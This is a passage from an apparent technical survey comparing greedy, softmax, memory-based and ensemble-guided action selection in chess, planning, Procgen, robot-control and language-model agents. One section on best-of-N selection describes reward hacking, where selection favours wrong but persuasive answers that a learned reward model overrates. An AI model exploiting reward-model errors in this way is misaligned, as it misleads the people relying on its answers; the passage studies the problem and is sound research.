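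In one game against a human rated 2145, the smallest model had a mate in three available but played a move that led to mate in five. The delay is harmless if the model follows through, but it has no memory of its plan and may switch to a different one on the next turn. Each extra move is also another chance to make a mistake. If the chance of a serious mistake is 1% per move, the chance of at least one is about 3% over three moves and 33% over forty.

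This failure can occur even when the values are exact. With perfect play afterwards, every winning move has a 100% chance of winning, so the program would keep choosing among ties indefinitely. The earlier argument that exact values prevent loops depended on discounting, which makes the value rise as the agent approaches its goal. With a discount factor of 0.99 per move, a mate in three would be worth 0.980 and a mate in five 0.961, a difference of about two and a half bins. A temperature cannot create a preference for quicker wins, because softmax gives tied moves equal probabilities.

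Ruoss and colleagues instead got the missing information from Stockfish. When the network rates all of its top five moves above 99% and Stockfish confirms this, the program plays the one Stockfish ranks highest. This works, but it makes the program depend on a search engine in positions where its own values are uninformative.

### Positions that have occurred before

The same program had a second problem because its network's input describes the current position but not the earlier ones. A chess game is drawn if the same position occurs three times, so the network may predict a 100% chance of winning for a move that immediately draws the game. This is the same difficulty as in the earlier tasks where two states look alike but need different actions.

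To fix this, the program keeps a record of the game outside the network. If a move would complete the third repetition, the program sets that move's win percentage to 50%. This check looks only one move ahead, so an opponent can still steer the program into a position where it cannot avoid a repetition.

Ruoss and colleagues used a temperature on Lichess to prevent opponents from beating the program repeatedly with the same sequence of moves. For the first five moves of each game, the program sampled from a softmax at τ = 0.005, then returned to greedy selection. If win percentages are on a scale from 0 to 1, a move rated one percentage point below the best is 14% as likely as the best move at this temperature, and a move rated five points below is almost never played.

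The game results are some evidence, but not proof, that indecision lowered the largest model's rating. The model was rated 2895 against humans and only 2299 against other programs. One explanation from Ruoss and colleagues is that humans resign in hopeless positions, whereas programs play on, so the model can still fail to win. They also suggest that the two groups' ratings are not comparable and that programs punish tactical mistakes more severely. They report no ratings without the two fixes, so the effect of either problem on the rating is unknown.

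Both failures appeared again in SOLIS, the chess program from *Latent Planning via Embedding Arithmetic* (Hamara, Hamerly and colleagues, 2025). SOLIS represents positions as points in an abstract space and looks for moves that lead in the direction of won positions. Unlike the earlier program, it searches a few turns ahead. In one game against a version of Stockfish limited to a rating of 2200, SOLIS reached a winning endgame but allowed a draw by repetition. In another, it had winning moves available for many turns but kept moving its king and rook back and forth. It moved no other piece in its last 34 moves, and the game was drawn.

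These games show that a shallow search does not solve the problem when it cannot tell a quick win from a slow one. They are not independent confirmation, though, because SOLIS trained on positions from the dataset of Ruoss and colleagues, with the same 100% label for every forced mate, and its input also left out the game history. Hamara and colleagues chose the two games as illustrations and did not count how many draws had these causes.

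### Remembering where the agent has been

The Sungka and chess reports show that greedy agents sometimes get stuck or waste winning positions, and they explain why in each case. They cannot show how common the problem is, because researchers tend to describe a stuck agent when they happen to notice one and to fix it before collecting their main results. Research on planning provides counts of such failures.

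In *Learning Generalized Policies Without Supervision Using GNNs*, Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner (2022) trained neural networks on small planning problems, such as stacking blocks or delivering packages, and tested them on larger ones. Each network estimates V(s), the number of steps from state s to the goal. The agent has an exact model of what each action does, so it evaluates every state it can reach in one step and moves to the one with the lowest estimate.

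They note that researchers often add noise to this choice, either by breaking ties at random or by applying a softmax to the estimates, which helps to avoid cycles. They left noise out because it would have made the results less clear, and tested two deterministic rules instead. The first always moves to the state with the lowest estimate. The second does the same but excludes states it has already visited, and the attempt fails if no unvisited state is reachable. Both rules used the same learned values and had a limit of 1,000 steps. The table gives the number of problems solved.

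| Type of problem | Problems | Greedy | Greedy without revisits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blocks, Delivery, Gripper and Miconic | 171 | 171 | 171 |
| Logistics | 28 | 0 | 17 |
| Reward | 15 | 3 | 11 |
| Spanner | 41 | 24 | 30 |
| Visitall | 14 | 11 | 14 |
| Total | 269 | 209 | 243 |

The greedy rule failed on 60 problems, or 22%. None of the problems had dead ends, states from which the goal can't be reached, so a deterministic agent could fail only by looping or running out of steps. Remembering visited states solved 34 of the 60 without changing the network. The overall failure rate depends on the mix of problems, because greedy selection solved every problem of four types and none in Logistics.

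Ståhlberg and colleagues traced most of the remaining failures to information that the network could not represent. In Logistics, the agent has to know which city a package inside a truck is in, but the network's design kept it from combining the facts needed to work this out. They added these facts to the description of each state and retrained the network. The greedy rule then solved 4 of the 28 problems, and the rule without revisits solved all 28, far more than it had solved without the added facts.

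The extra solutions were often inefficient. In the first Logistics test, the agent's plans were almost ten times as long as the shortest ones on the 15 problems where the researchers could compare them. With the added facts, they were still more than five times as long. Forbidding revisits stops the agent from going in circles, but the agent may still try many useless new states before it reaches the goal.

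The training method also affected how often the agent looped. Ståhlberg and colleagues trained their main networks to satisfy

V(s) ≥ 1 + min_s′ V(s′),

where s′ ranges over the states that the agent can reach in one step. If this holds everywhere except at the goal, each greedy move lowers the estimate by at least 1, so the agent can never return to an earlier state. The estimates don't have to equal the true distances. When the researchers instead trained networks to satisfy the equation with an equals sign, as ordinary value learning does, the greedy rule solved 165 problems and the rule without revisits solved 199. Those networks solved none of the 20 block-stacking problems under either rule. Finding the shortest plan for such problems is computationally hard, and a network that tries to learn exact shortest distances may end up with values that are no use even to an agent with a perfect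 memory.

The tests included no softmax rule, so their counts do not show whether memory works better than a temperature. One clear advantage of memory is that it changes the agent's behaviour only after a state repeats, whereas softmax selection can cause a mistake on any step.

Memory helps only if the agent can recognise a state it has visited before. That is easy for a planner, whose states are exact lists of facts. In a video game with a running clock, every screen looks new, so a list of visited screens would never stop a loop. The agent would need to ignore the clock without ignoring details that matter.

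A strict ban on revisiting states can also trap an agent in a dead-end corridor, because it can leave only through squares it has already visited. A less strict rule would forbid only repeating an action in the same state. It would have made the Sungka agent try a different house on its second attempt, without any randomness. But the rule assumes that an action that achieved nothing once will achieve nothing again. In the simulated network attacks, each attack succeeds with some probability, so repeating one that has just failed may be the right choice.

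## Experiments on unseen levels: randomness guided by disagreement

Q-values alone do not show where an agent should randomise, so it needs another sign that its values are unreliable. One approach is to train several networks and treat disagreement among them as that sign. Most tests of such agents use games in which all the test levels are ones that the agent did not see in training.

### Two hundred training levels

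Procgen, the benchmark in Keshari's comparison of action rules, has 16 simple video games with generated levels. Levels can differ in layout, colours and the positions of objects. The agent sees an image of 64 by 64 pixels. In the usual test, it trains on 200 levels for 25 million steps and then plays levels it has not seen.

Two of the games are mazes viewed from above. In Maze, a mouse must reach a piece of cheese. In Heist, the player collects coloured keys and opens the matching locks to reach a gem. Both games give 10 points for success and nothing for failure, so an average score of 6 means the agent solved 60% of the levels. *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues, 2023) lists reference scores of 5 for Maze and 3.5 for Heist, from agents trained without seeing the screen. In the paper's tests on new levels, PPO scored only 5.6 in Maze and 2.4 in Heist.

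Procgen scores for policy networks probably already include some randomness. Keshari examined the evaluation code of twelve projects. The eleven that test on new levels all sample actions from their policy networks, nine of them without an explicit setting where the test runs. One project from 2025 samples actions for PPO but uses the argmax for DQN, so comparing those two agents also compares two action rules.

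### LEEP: four policies on resampled levels

Ghosh and colleagues designed LEEP as an approximate solution to the epistemic POMDP, the problem of acting well when limited training leaves several environments possible. LEEP uses PPO, so it works with action probabilities instead of Q-values. It has four steps:

1. Draw from the training levels at random, with replacement, to make four overlapping sets. A set of 200 draws contains about 127 different levels.
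2. Train one policy on each set.
3. Combine the four policies by taking, for each action, the highest probability that any of them gives it, then rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1.
4. At every update, penalise each policy for differing from the combined one.

For policies π_1 to π_4, the combined policy and the loss for policy i are

π(a|s) = max_i π_i(a|s) / Σ_b max_i π_i(b|s),

L_i = L_PPO(π_i) + α E[ KL(π_i‖π) ],

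where the average covers states that policy i visits in its own levels, and α = 1 in the experiments.

Suppose three policies go left with probability 95% and right with probability 5%, and the fourth does the opposite. The highest probability for each direction is 95%, so the combined policy goes left or right with equal probability. A plain average would go left 72.5% of the time. The √p rule would go left 63% of the time if each policy counted as a quarter of the agent's belief. If all four policies go left with probability 95%, so does the combined policy. The combined policy is therefore more random when different training levels led to different choices.

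The penalty discourages disagreement unrelated to uncertainty. Without it, two policies might learn to pass an obstacle on different sides, and a mixture of them could move back and forth in front of it. Ghosh and colleagues prove a lower bound on the combined policy's return that improves as the members become easier to imitate with a single policy. The proof requires a penalty weight of at least √2·r_max/((1−γ)²n), where n is the number of policies and r_max is the largest reward. For four policies, rewards of at most 1 and γ = 0.999, a usual setting in Procgen, this minimum is about 350,000. Ghosh and colleagues chose the weight of 1 by trying four values in Maze, so the theorem motivates LEEP but does not guarantee its performance.

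Over five runs per game, LEEP beat PPO on new levels of Maze, Heist and Dodgeball, and matched it on BigFish with less variation between runs. With only 50 training levels in Maze, PPO got worse at new levels as it trained and ended below its random starting policy, but LEEP did not. When Zisselman and colleagues trained both for 50 million steps, LEEP averaged 6.8 to PPO's 5.8 in Maze, and 4.4 to PPO's 2.5 in Heist.

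Ghosh and colleagues also tested variants of LEEP. An ensemble without the penalty did better than PPO in Maze but worse than LEEP. Averaging the probabilities instead of taking the highest also lowered the score on new levels. Distral, a similar method for learning several tasks at once, learned the training levels faster but did not improve play on new ones.

These comparisons do not test random against greedy selection, because each variant changes the training and the PPO baseline probably sampled its actions too. Ghosh and colleagues built LEEP on code from an earlier Procgen project, and Keshari found that this code samples actions by default. The baseline that LEEP outperformed in Maze was therefore probably random as well, but its randomness did not come from disagreement.

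### ExpGen: explore when the ensemble disagrees

Choosing at random among a few actions can be a slow way out of a maze. Zisselman and colleagues instead trained a separate policy to explore. Their algorithm, ExpGen, uses ten PPO policies that seek the game's reward and an eleventh network that seeks unfamiliar screens. The exploring network's reward at step t is

r_t = log ‖s_t − s_near‖,

where s_t is the current screen, shrunk to 21 by 21 pixels, and s_near is the second most similar screen from earlier in the episode. Standing still or turning back earns little, because the agent has just seen almost the same screen. Reaching the goal ends the episode and with it the supply of new screens, so the exploring policy learns to avoid the goal. It needs the other ten policies to finish a level.

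At each step of a test, the ten reward-seeking policies each sample an action. If at least k of them choose the same one, the agent takes it. Otherwise the exploring policy takes over for a random number of steps. The number is random because a fixed one could create a new loop, in which the exploring policy moves the agent from one square to the next and the ensemble moves it straight back.

ExpGen relies on exploration carrying over to new levels better than reward seeking does. Zisselman and colleagues measured the generalisation gap, which is the drop in score from training levels to new ones, divided by the training score. They scored each policy on the reward it was trained to seek.

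| Game | Gap for exploring | Gap for reward seeking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maze | 1.7% | 38.8% |
| Jumper | 8.5% | 27.5% |
| Miner | 4.3% | 13.1% |

The 1.7% gap for Maze is favourable. In a separate search over which similar screen to use, the gap ranged from 7.7% to 19.7%, with 7.7% for the setting ExpGen uses. All of these are well below 38.8%. A small gap is not enough by itself because, as Jiang and colleagues point out, a random policy has no gap. But the exploring policy was clearly better than random. In Maze, it earned over 90% of the score of a hand-written rule that follows the right-hand wall, and it explored the whole reachable area in 70% of mazes.

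A policy that seeks reward can memorise a route for each training level. Zisselman and colleagues showed this by hiding the walls and the goal, so that an agent saw only its own position. After training on 128 mazes, an agent with memory solved 85% of them but did no better than a random policy on new ones. The agent had apparently learned to recognise each training maze from its own movements and recall the route. Memory used this way does not help on new mazes, but the exploring policy still needs memory to keep track of where it has been.

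The table gives average scores on new levels after 25 million steps of training.

| Game | PPO | LEEP | ExpGen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maze | 5.6 | 6.6 | 8.3 |
| Heist | 2.4 | 4.5 | 7.4 |
| Jumper | 5.8 | 5.4 | 6.7 |
| BigFish | 2.9 | 4.9 | 6.0 |
| Dodgeball | 2.2 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| Miner | 7.8 | 1.1 | 8.0 |
| StarPilot | 24.9 | 3.2 | 31.0 |
| BossFight | 7.4 | 0.5 | 7.7 |
| Plunder | 7.8 | 4.4 | 5.5 |

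ExpGen solved 83% of new mazes, compared with 66% for LEEP, the previous best. In Heist it solved 74%, compared with 45% for LEEP. The same approach also raised the score of IDAAC, a stronger training method than PPO, from 5.6 to 7.8 in Maze and from 3.5 to 7.2 in Heist. Some of the gain in Heist comes from playing better on all levels, not just new ones, because ExpGen also solved 94% of the training levels there, compared with 61% for PPO.

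LEEP did badly even on the training levels of Miner, StarPilot and BossFight, scoring 5.3 in StarPilot against 29.0 for PPO. It never learned these games well, so random moves at test time don't fully explain its very low scores on unseen levels. Its four policies also split the amount of play that a single PPO policy gets.

Zisselman and colleagues set the number of votes needed for agreement separately for each game. The ensemble acts when six of the ten policies agree in Maze and when eight agree in Heist. In StarPilot, BossFight, FruitBot, CoinRun and Leaper, they require only one vote. This threshold is always met, so the agent never explores in those five games. This fits Keshari's finding that greedy selection beat sampling in FruitBot and BossFight, though sampling did better in CoinRun. Exploration therefore cannot explain ExpGen's lead over PPO in StarPilot, and that lead may come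 from combining ten policies.

### What plain random moves achieve

Zisselman and colleagues also tested a version of ExpGen that takes a random action whenever the ensemble disagrees. This version keeps the reward-seeking ensemble and the rule for detecting disagreement, so it differs from the original only in how the agent acts after detecting it.

| Agent in Maze | Training levels | New levels |
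| --- | --- | --- |
| ExpGen | 9.6 | 8.2 |
| LEEP | 9.4 | 6.6 |
| Ensemble with random moves | 9.3 | 6.2 |
| PPO | 9.1 | 5.6 |
| PPO with memory | 9.5 | 5.4 |

In Maze, random moves raised the score by 0.6 over PPO, and the exploring policy raised it by 2.6. Knowing when to deviate from the usual choice therefore helped little unless the agent also had a good way to explore.

Suppose an agent is at the closed end of a corridor, ten squares from the exit, and picks one of four directions at random at each step. Two directions lead into the side walls, and moves in the other two often cancel out. The agent needs 220 steps on average to get out, whereas one that walks straight to the exit needs ten. In a later dataset, human players of Maze get at most 500 steps per level, so one such corridor could use up almost half an episode.

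The experiment did not include softmax selection. Softmax sampling would choose highly rated actions more often than uniform random selection does, which helps if the ratings are roughly right. But successive draws would still be independent, and the agent would still not remember which corridors it had tried. ExpGen's exploring policy has both persistence and memory, so the result does not show how much each contributes.

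Zisselman and colleagues warn that exploring at test time needs safeguards where a wrong action can be disastrous. They suggest adding an ensemble that estimates each action's advantage and using its estimates to weigh the agreement. The ensemble's members should agree that an unsafe action has a low advantage, so the agent would not choose it. They did not test this idea. It would depend on the advantage estimates being right in unfamiliar states, where errors tend to be largest.

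### EDE: using disagreement to learn better Q-values

Jiang and colleagues' agent, EDE, is closer to a standard DQN because it chooses actions from learned Q-values. It uses disagreement during training to decide what to explore. Better exploration should make the Q-values accurate in more of the states the agent can reach in a new level.

Jiang and colleagues illustrate this with the five-by-five grid described earlier. In the test, the agent starts in a new corner, diagonally opposite the goal and eight moves away. They compared ε-greedy exploration with a rule that takes the action with the highest value of

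Q(s,a) + c √( ln t / N(s,a) ),

where t is the number of steps so far, N(s,a) is how often the agent has tried the action in that state, and c sets the size of the bonus. With c = 1, the bonus at step 10,000 is about 1.5 for an action tried four times and 0.1 for one tried a thousand times.

Each agent trained for 1,000 episodes in each of 100 trials, using a table instead of a neural network. Both learned to play perfectly from the training corner. From the new corner, the agent trained with the bonus reliably found the best route, while the agent trained with ε-greedy exploration did much worse and varied widely between trials. Jiang and colleagues call the ε-greedy agent "Greedy" because of how it explored during training. The experiment does not compare greedy and random selection at test time.

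A greedy agent caught in a loop would score −10 by the 250-step limit, compared with 1.72 for the best route. Random moves at test time might eventually free it, but exploring the rest of the grid during training made the greedy choices right in the first place. Jiang and colleagues cite theory that also supports exploring widely during training. The number of steps Q-learning needs to learn accurate values everywhere is inversely proportional to how often exploration reaches the rarest state-action pair.

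In Procgen, where counting visits is impractical, EDE uses one network with several output heads, each of which predicts a range of possible returns for every action. If two heads both predict a return of 0 or 10 with equal probability, their predictions match, and the uncertainty comes from chance, so more data would not reduce it. If one head predicts a return of 2 and the other predicts 8, the average is again 5, but the heads disagree, and more data could reduce the disagreement. EDE's exploration bonus measures only this second kind of uncertainty. Several copies of the agent collect experience at once, each with a different bonus size, to keep the data varied.

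Across the 16 games, EDE's median score was almost three times that of QR-DQN, the best earlier value-based agent on Procgen. Its average score was competitive with IDAAC's. Jiang and colleagues then changed the exploration method to find what caused the improvement. Removing either the disagreement bonus or the variation between copies lowered the scores. A bonus for total uncertainty, including uncertainty due to chance, did significantly worse than a bonus for disagreement alone. Repeating each random action for several steps helped only slightly, which suggests that persistent exploration is not enough if it ignores what the agent already knows.

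All of these tests change how the agent trains, but not how it acts afterwards. Greedy looping is therefore a plausible cause if a value-based agent like EDE fails in a maze, but these experiments don't show whether it is the cause. Keshari found that EDE's released code uses ε = 0.05, so its tests were not purely greedy either. If three of the 15 buttons make the move the agent needs, as for left and right in Miner, random actions produce that move about once in 100 visits. That would end many simple loops within an episode. An escape that takes two such moves in a row would need about 10,000 attempts, so the agent could still get stuck in loops that take more than one such move to escape.

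*Explore-Go* (2024) also changes training by adding phases of pure exploration that last up to 200 steps. It may have improved PPO's scores on new levels of BigFish, Plunder and StarPilot. In these games, other objects keep moving, so the agent meets very different situations even if it hardly moves.

### Work since 2025

Longer training has not solved the problem for PPO in Heist. In Keshari's longer run of 25 million steps, the networks got much better at the training levels, but sampling from them still solved only about 30% of new levels, no better than random moves. Greedy selection from the same networks solved 9%.

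Exploratory behaviour also carries over to new levels when the agent learns it from people. Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025), in *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, recorded people playing 200 levels of Maze and Heist. Some players saw the whole level, while others saw only the area around their character and had to search for the goal. The researchers trained networks with memory to imitate each group. Both networks saw the full screen, so they differed only in the behaviour they copied.

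The two networks did about equally well on the training levels. On new levels, the network that imitated the searching players kept improving with further training, while the one that imitated the fully informed players got slightly worse. Searching players averaged 52 steps in the first 100 mazes and fully informed players averaged 29, so the searching players' recordings also contained more data. In a control experiment, the network that imitated the fully informed players received extra recordings to match the total number of steps, but it still overfitted.

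Zisselman and colleagues found a larger effect with a robot arm that inserts pegs into holes. After training on two other shapes, a policy that imitated fully informed operators inserted a plus-shaped peg 20% of the time and an elliptical one 17% of the time. A policy that imitated operators who could not see the hole's shape succeeded 100% and 96% of the time. These operators took longer because they had to search for the right fit. Moderate noise in the operators' view also helped, but heavy noise cut the operators' own success rate to 58% and removed most of the benefit. These policies have no ensemble and no rule for detecting disagreement. They learned to search from the demonstrations, so they do not need a separate source of randomness to start exploring.

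## Experiments with large action spaces: choosing among sampled candidates

A DQN can compare every action in an Atari game because there are at most 18. A robot's action is a list of continuous numbers, and many recent robot policies plan several moves at once, in a block called a chunk. In one group of cube-moving tasks in *Diffusion Policy Improvement with Proposal-Conditioned Refinement Flows* (Ha, Lee and Park, 2026), a chunk contains 25 numbers. Trying only ten values for each number would take 10²⁵ evaluations of the Q-function. A language model has even more possible actions if a whole answer counts as one action. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token answers.

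The usual substitute for the exact maximum is best-of-N selection. A base policy, often trained only to imitate recorded behaviour, samples N candidates. A learned Q-function or reward model scores each candidate, and the agent keeps the highest-scoring one.

### What the base policy contributes

The exact maximum might be undesirable even if it could be found. A search over all 25-number chunks would mostly cover motions unlike anything in the training data, where Q-values are likely to be most overestimated. Best-of-N restricts the search because it makes any given action at most N times as likely as under the base policy. With N = 8, an action that the base policy proposes once in a million draws is chosen at most eight times in a million.

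In *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Shan and colleagues (2026) measured how far policies drift when trained against a Q-function. They defined a region meant to contain about 95% of an imitation policy's actions. The imitation policy's actions fell outside this region 6.8% of the time, compared with 16.8% and 31.3% for two policies trained with the help of Q-values. On 30 simulated control tasks, they then replaced a policy trained against Q-values with best-of-N selection from a pure imitation policy. With one standard way of learning the Q-values, average success rose from 47.9% to 68.5%.

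Varying the candidates too much can make selection less successful than using a single candidate. In *Verify, Act, Distill*, Hiratsuka, Yamamori and Morimoto (2026) worked with a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot motions. Their system scored eight candidates and executed an average weighted towards the best ones. On long tasks, a partly trained model succeeded 17% of the time with one candidate and 42% with eight. They had varied the candidates by multiplying the random noise that the model starts from by 1.2. When they multiplied it by 2 instead, success fell to 7%.

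### N as a greediness setting

With N = 1 the agent follows the base policy, and as N grows it approaches greedy selection among the actions the base policy can propose. The optimizer's curse also grows with N. If the candidates are equally good and their Q-value estimates have independent normal errors with standard deviation 1, the selected candidate's average error rises from about 1.5 at N = 10 to about 2.5 at N = 100.

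Adding candidates can still improve the choice. If the true values vary as much as the errors do, and both are normal, the top-scoring of 100 candidates scores 3.5 above the average candidate. Half of that excess is error and half is higher true value. In this model, the chosen action keeps improving as N increases, but more and more slowly. A large N does harm when the most overestimated actions are bad ones.

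Best-of-N can also let an agent escape a loop, because the agent draws new candidates each time it returns to a state. Suppose the base policy proposes the right action half the time and a wrong one half the time, and the Q-function rates the wrong one higher. The agent then takes the right action only if all N candidates are right, which takes 16 visits on average at N = 4, 256 at N = 8 and about 65,000 at N = 16. Unlike the escape times for softmax selection, these averages don't depend on how far the Q-function overrates the wrong action.

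Papers differ in how many candidates they sample and how they choose one. *Diffusion Actor-Critic* (2024) keeps the best of 10 candidates and lists candidate counts of 32, 50 and 128 for three earlier methods. *Taming OOD Actions for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) samples one of 50 to 200 candidates from a softmax over their Q-values.

### A temperature over scored candidates

The softmax version is known as soft best-of-N in work on language models. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that, as N grows, its choices approach the distribution

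π(a) ∝ p(a) exp(r(a)/τ),

where p(a) is the probability of a under the base policy and r(a) is its score. The KL divergence between the two shrinks like 1/N. At a high temperature the agent goes back to following the base policy. This makes a high temperature much less dangerous than it is for a DQN, whose choices become uniformly random.

An invented example shows how N and τ interact. A language model answers a question correctly 60% of the time, and the reward model gives correct answers a score of 7. Another 38% of answers are wrong and score 5, and the remaining 2% are wrong but persuasive and score 10. The table gives the chance that the selected answer is correct.

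| Candidates | Keep the highest score | Softmax, τ = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 4 | 90% | 73% |
| 8 | 85% | 74% |
| 100 | 13% | 73% |

Best-of-4 is more accurate than softmax at any N in the table. With 100 candidates, though, at least one wrong answer will almost certainly score high, and picking the highest score then selects it. Softmax is less accurate at small N, but its accuracy hardly depends on N. If N is easy to change, reducing it is better protection here than using softmax.

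Researchers call this decline overoptimization or reward hacking, and *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) lists several studies that observed it in language models. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) attributes it to the mismatch between the learned and true rewards. The paper treats both N and the softmax temperature as controls on how strongly selection favors candidates with high learned reward.

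Whether best-of-N performs poorly also depends on the measure of success. Earlier criticism used the average true reward. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, prove that under mild conditions best-of-N with a well-tuned N is optimal for win rate, the share of comparisons in which the selected answer is preferred. Win rate penalises rare disastrous answers much less than average reward does, because it counts a disastrous answer as one loss, the same as a slightly worse one.

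### When there is a best temperature

Halder and Pehlevan (2026), in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, derive an optimal temperature for soft best-of-N. Their main model is a regression problem in which a "teacher" rule produces the true numerical answers. A predictor trained on noisy examples gives a normal distribution over possible answers to each new question. The system draws N answers from that distribution and picks one by softmax over their scores. An answer's score is the negative of its squared distance from the reward model's estimate, which may differ from the teacher's answer. The loss is the squared distance from the teacher's answer.

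They also give a version for any base distribution, loss and score. At high temperatures, the average loss is approximately

L − (1 − 1/N) A/τ + ½ (1 − 1/N)(1 − 2/N) B/τ²,

where L is the loss without selection. A is minus the covariance of loss and score, so it is positive if better answers tend to score higher. B is the covariance between the loss and the squared distance of a score from the average score. It is positive if answers with unusual scores, high or low, tend to be bad. Setting the derivative to zero gives

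τ* = (1 − 2/N) B/A.

The formula requires more than two candidates, because the last term of the approximation vanishes at N = 2. It also requires A and B to be positive. A reward model that scores unusual answers unreliably has a larger B, which raises the best temperature.

The formula holds only when the temperature is well above the spread of the scores, and the temperature it gives can be too low to meet that condition. In the invented example, A is 0.42 and B is 0.43, so τ* is about 1.0 for large N. The true optimum is about 2, and at τ = 1 a large set of candidates yields a correct answer only 57% of the time, less often than with no selection. Similarly, in the regression model, if the reward model agrees exactly with the teacher, keeping the highest-scoring candidate is always best and the loss falls like 1/N², but the high-temperature formula still gives a positive temperature.

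Halder and Pehlevan tested the predictions on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Llama-3-8B-Instruct generated the answers, and a second language model, Mistral-7B, judged each on a scale from 0 to 10. As the theory predicts, the error was lowest at intermediate values of temperature and N, and a more detailed prompt, which made the judge stronger, lowered the best temperature. Accuracy rose from 77% to 87% with a specialised model that checks each step of a solution, but by only one percentage point with the general-purpose judge.

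Halder and Pehlevan acknowledge that the agreement is qualitative. They did not calculate τ* from measured quantities and compare it with the best temperature in the experiment. The judge's scores are also noisy. In one example, a solution calculates 9 × 2 as 20 but then states the correct final answer, 18. The judge gave it 0 with the short prompt and 5 with the detailed one, though the experiment counts it as fully correct.

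### Whole answers and single steps

A reward model for whole answers scores a finished text, with no later choices left to predict, so it is not a Q-function in the usual sense. A Q-function for single steps has to estimate the final reward from an unfinished text, and that reward depends on how the language model continues. The GSM8K tests used even the step-checking model to choose among complete solutions rather than to decide what to write next.

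Q-guided decoding uses a Q-function to choose each token. The system multiplies the language model's probability for each possible token by exp(Q/τ), rescales the results to add up to 1 and samples from them. It can also find the exact maximum, because the vocabulary is finite. With sampling, small risks add up over the tokens of an answer, as they do over the steps of a game. Choosing among finished answers takes only one draw, so a temperature that works well there may be far too high for choosing individual tokens.

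The language-model studies above select among complete answers, so they do not show whether argmax or softmax is better for token-level Q-values. *D-DOIT* (2026) provides a somewhat closer test. It steers a model that generates sequences by gradual refinement, choosing among eight candidates at each guided step. The scores reflect a goal related to HepG2, a human liver cell line.

With a weak preference for high scores, soft selection took the top candidate 78% of the time and reached a final reward of 4.89, compared with 5.15 for argmax. With a preference eight times as strong, it took the top candidate 96% of the time and reached 5.24. Argmax at every step therefore did not produce the highest final reward. The difference of 0.09 is small, however, and the same reward guided the selection, so the result does not show that the sequences were truly better.

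### Following the gradient of a Q-function

Sampling many candidates takes a lot of computation when each one requires running a large network. Because robot actions are continuous, the slope of the Q-function also shows which small change to an action would raise its estimated value. Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, compared several ways of using this slope at test time. Their base policies, trained only by imitation, were flow policies, which turn random noise into an action in ten small steps, each following a learned velocity v.

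Their own method, Q-Guided Flow (QGF), makes a rough guess at the finished action during each step and computes the slope there. If a is the unfinished action at time t, which runs from 0 to 1, the guess and the next action are

â = a + (1 − t) v,

a ← a + 0.1 [ v + (1/β) ∇Q(s,â) ].

The aim is to sample actions in proportion to p(a) exp(Q(s,a)/β). Here β acts as a temperature, and a larger weight 1/β makes the agent greedier. The agent can still act differently when it returns to the same state because the starting noise is random.

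Zhou and colleagues trained two Q-functions and used the lower of their two estimates. An action with estimates of 1.5 and 0.9 is therefore valued at 0.9, which makes it less likely that an action is chosen because of a single overestimate. Taking the lower estimate does not help if both are too high for the same action. In the main comparison, all methods used the same pair of Q-functions, so the differences in results come from how each method used them.

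The tasks came from OGBench, a benchmark of simulated robot control. A robot arm had to arrange three or four cubes, solve a button puzzle or handle several objects in a scene. The table gives success rates averaged over five tasks per group and ten training runs.

| Method | Three cubes | Four cubes | Puzzle | Scene |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient steps on the finished action | 18.5% | 0.4% | 7.2% | 20.9% |
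| Slope at the unfinished action | 50.3% | 3.9% | 33.9% | 86.9% |
| Slope traced back through all remaining steps | 60.7% | 8.2% | 18.3% | 68.3% |
| QGF | 70.1% | 6.9% | 47.6% | 87.0% |
| EDP, which trains the policy on Q-values | 74.3% | 13.8% | 38.2% | 78.1% |

QGF averages 53% over the four groups, compared with 51% for EDP, the best method that trains the policy on Q-values. Changing QGF's guidance weight does not require retraining the policy. Changing a finished action was much less effective than guiding it while it was being generated.

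Best-of-N performed well but needed far more computation than QGF. It did worse than QGF with 4 candidates and slightly better with 16. Generating 4 candidates with QGF and keeping the best one worked about as well as plain best-of-16.

The method that computed the slope at the unfinished action found actions with higher estimated values than best-of-N did, but it performed poorly in the tasks. Its actions were also the furthest from those in the training data. The Q-function had trained only on finished actions, so its slope at an unfinished one was unreliable, and following that slope led to actions whose values it overestimated. QGF also performed worse when the guidance weight was too high. Training the Q-function on less data lowered success on some tasks, while training the base policy on less data made little difference.

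### Argmax against softmax in robot control

Ha and colleagues compared uniform, softmax and argmax selection among Q-scored candidates. Their policy proposed four or eight candidates, and a second learned network adjusted the chosen one. The table gives success rates averaged over three training runs, with the paper's inverse temperatures converted to τ.

| Tasks and softmax temperature | Candidates | Uniform | Softmax | Argmax |
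| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humanoid maze, τ = 0.033 | 4 | 68.8% | 70.1% | 70.0% |
| Humanoid maze, τ = 0.033 | 8 | 68.7% | 66.0% | 69.2% |
| Scene, τ = 0.33 | 4 | 74.0% | 89.5% | 94.9% |
| Scene, τ = 0.33 | 8 | 74.1% | 90.7% | 92.8% |
| Two cubes, τ = 0.33 | 4 | 50.3% | 61.3% | 63.3% |
| Two cubes, τ = 0.33 | 8 | 49.6% | 60.1% | 58.7% |

Argmax had the highest average in four of the six rows, but only its 5.4-point lead in Scene with four candidates was clearly larger than the variation between runs, which was about one point there. In the humanoid maze, uniform selection did about as well as the other two rules, so the Q-values contributed little to the choice. Doubling the number of candidates did not reliably help either of those two rules.

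These results slightly favour argmax, but they provide little evidence about greedy selection in a DQN. Under all three rules, the agent drew new candidates at each decision and the second network added a random adjustment, so even argmax did not always produce the same action in the same state. Ha and colleagues had tuned the temperatures for training the second network, so a temperature tuned for selection might do better.

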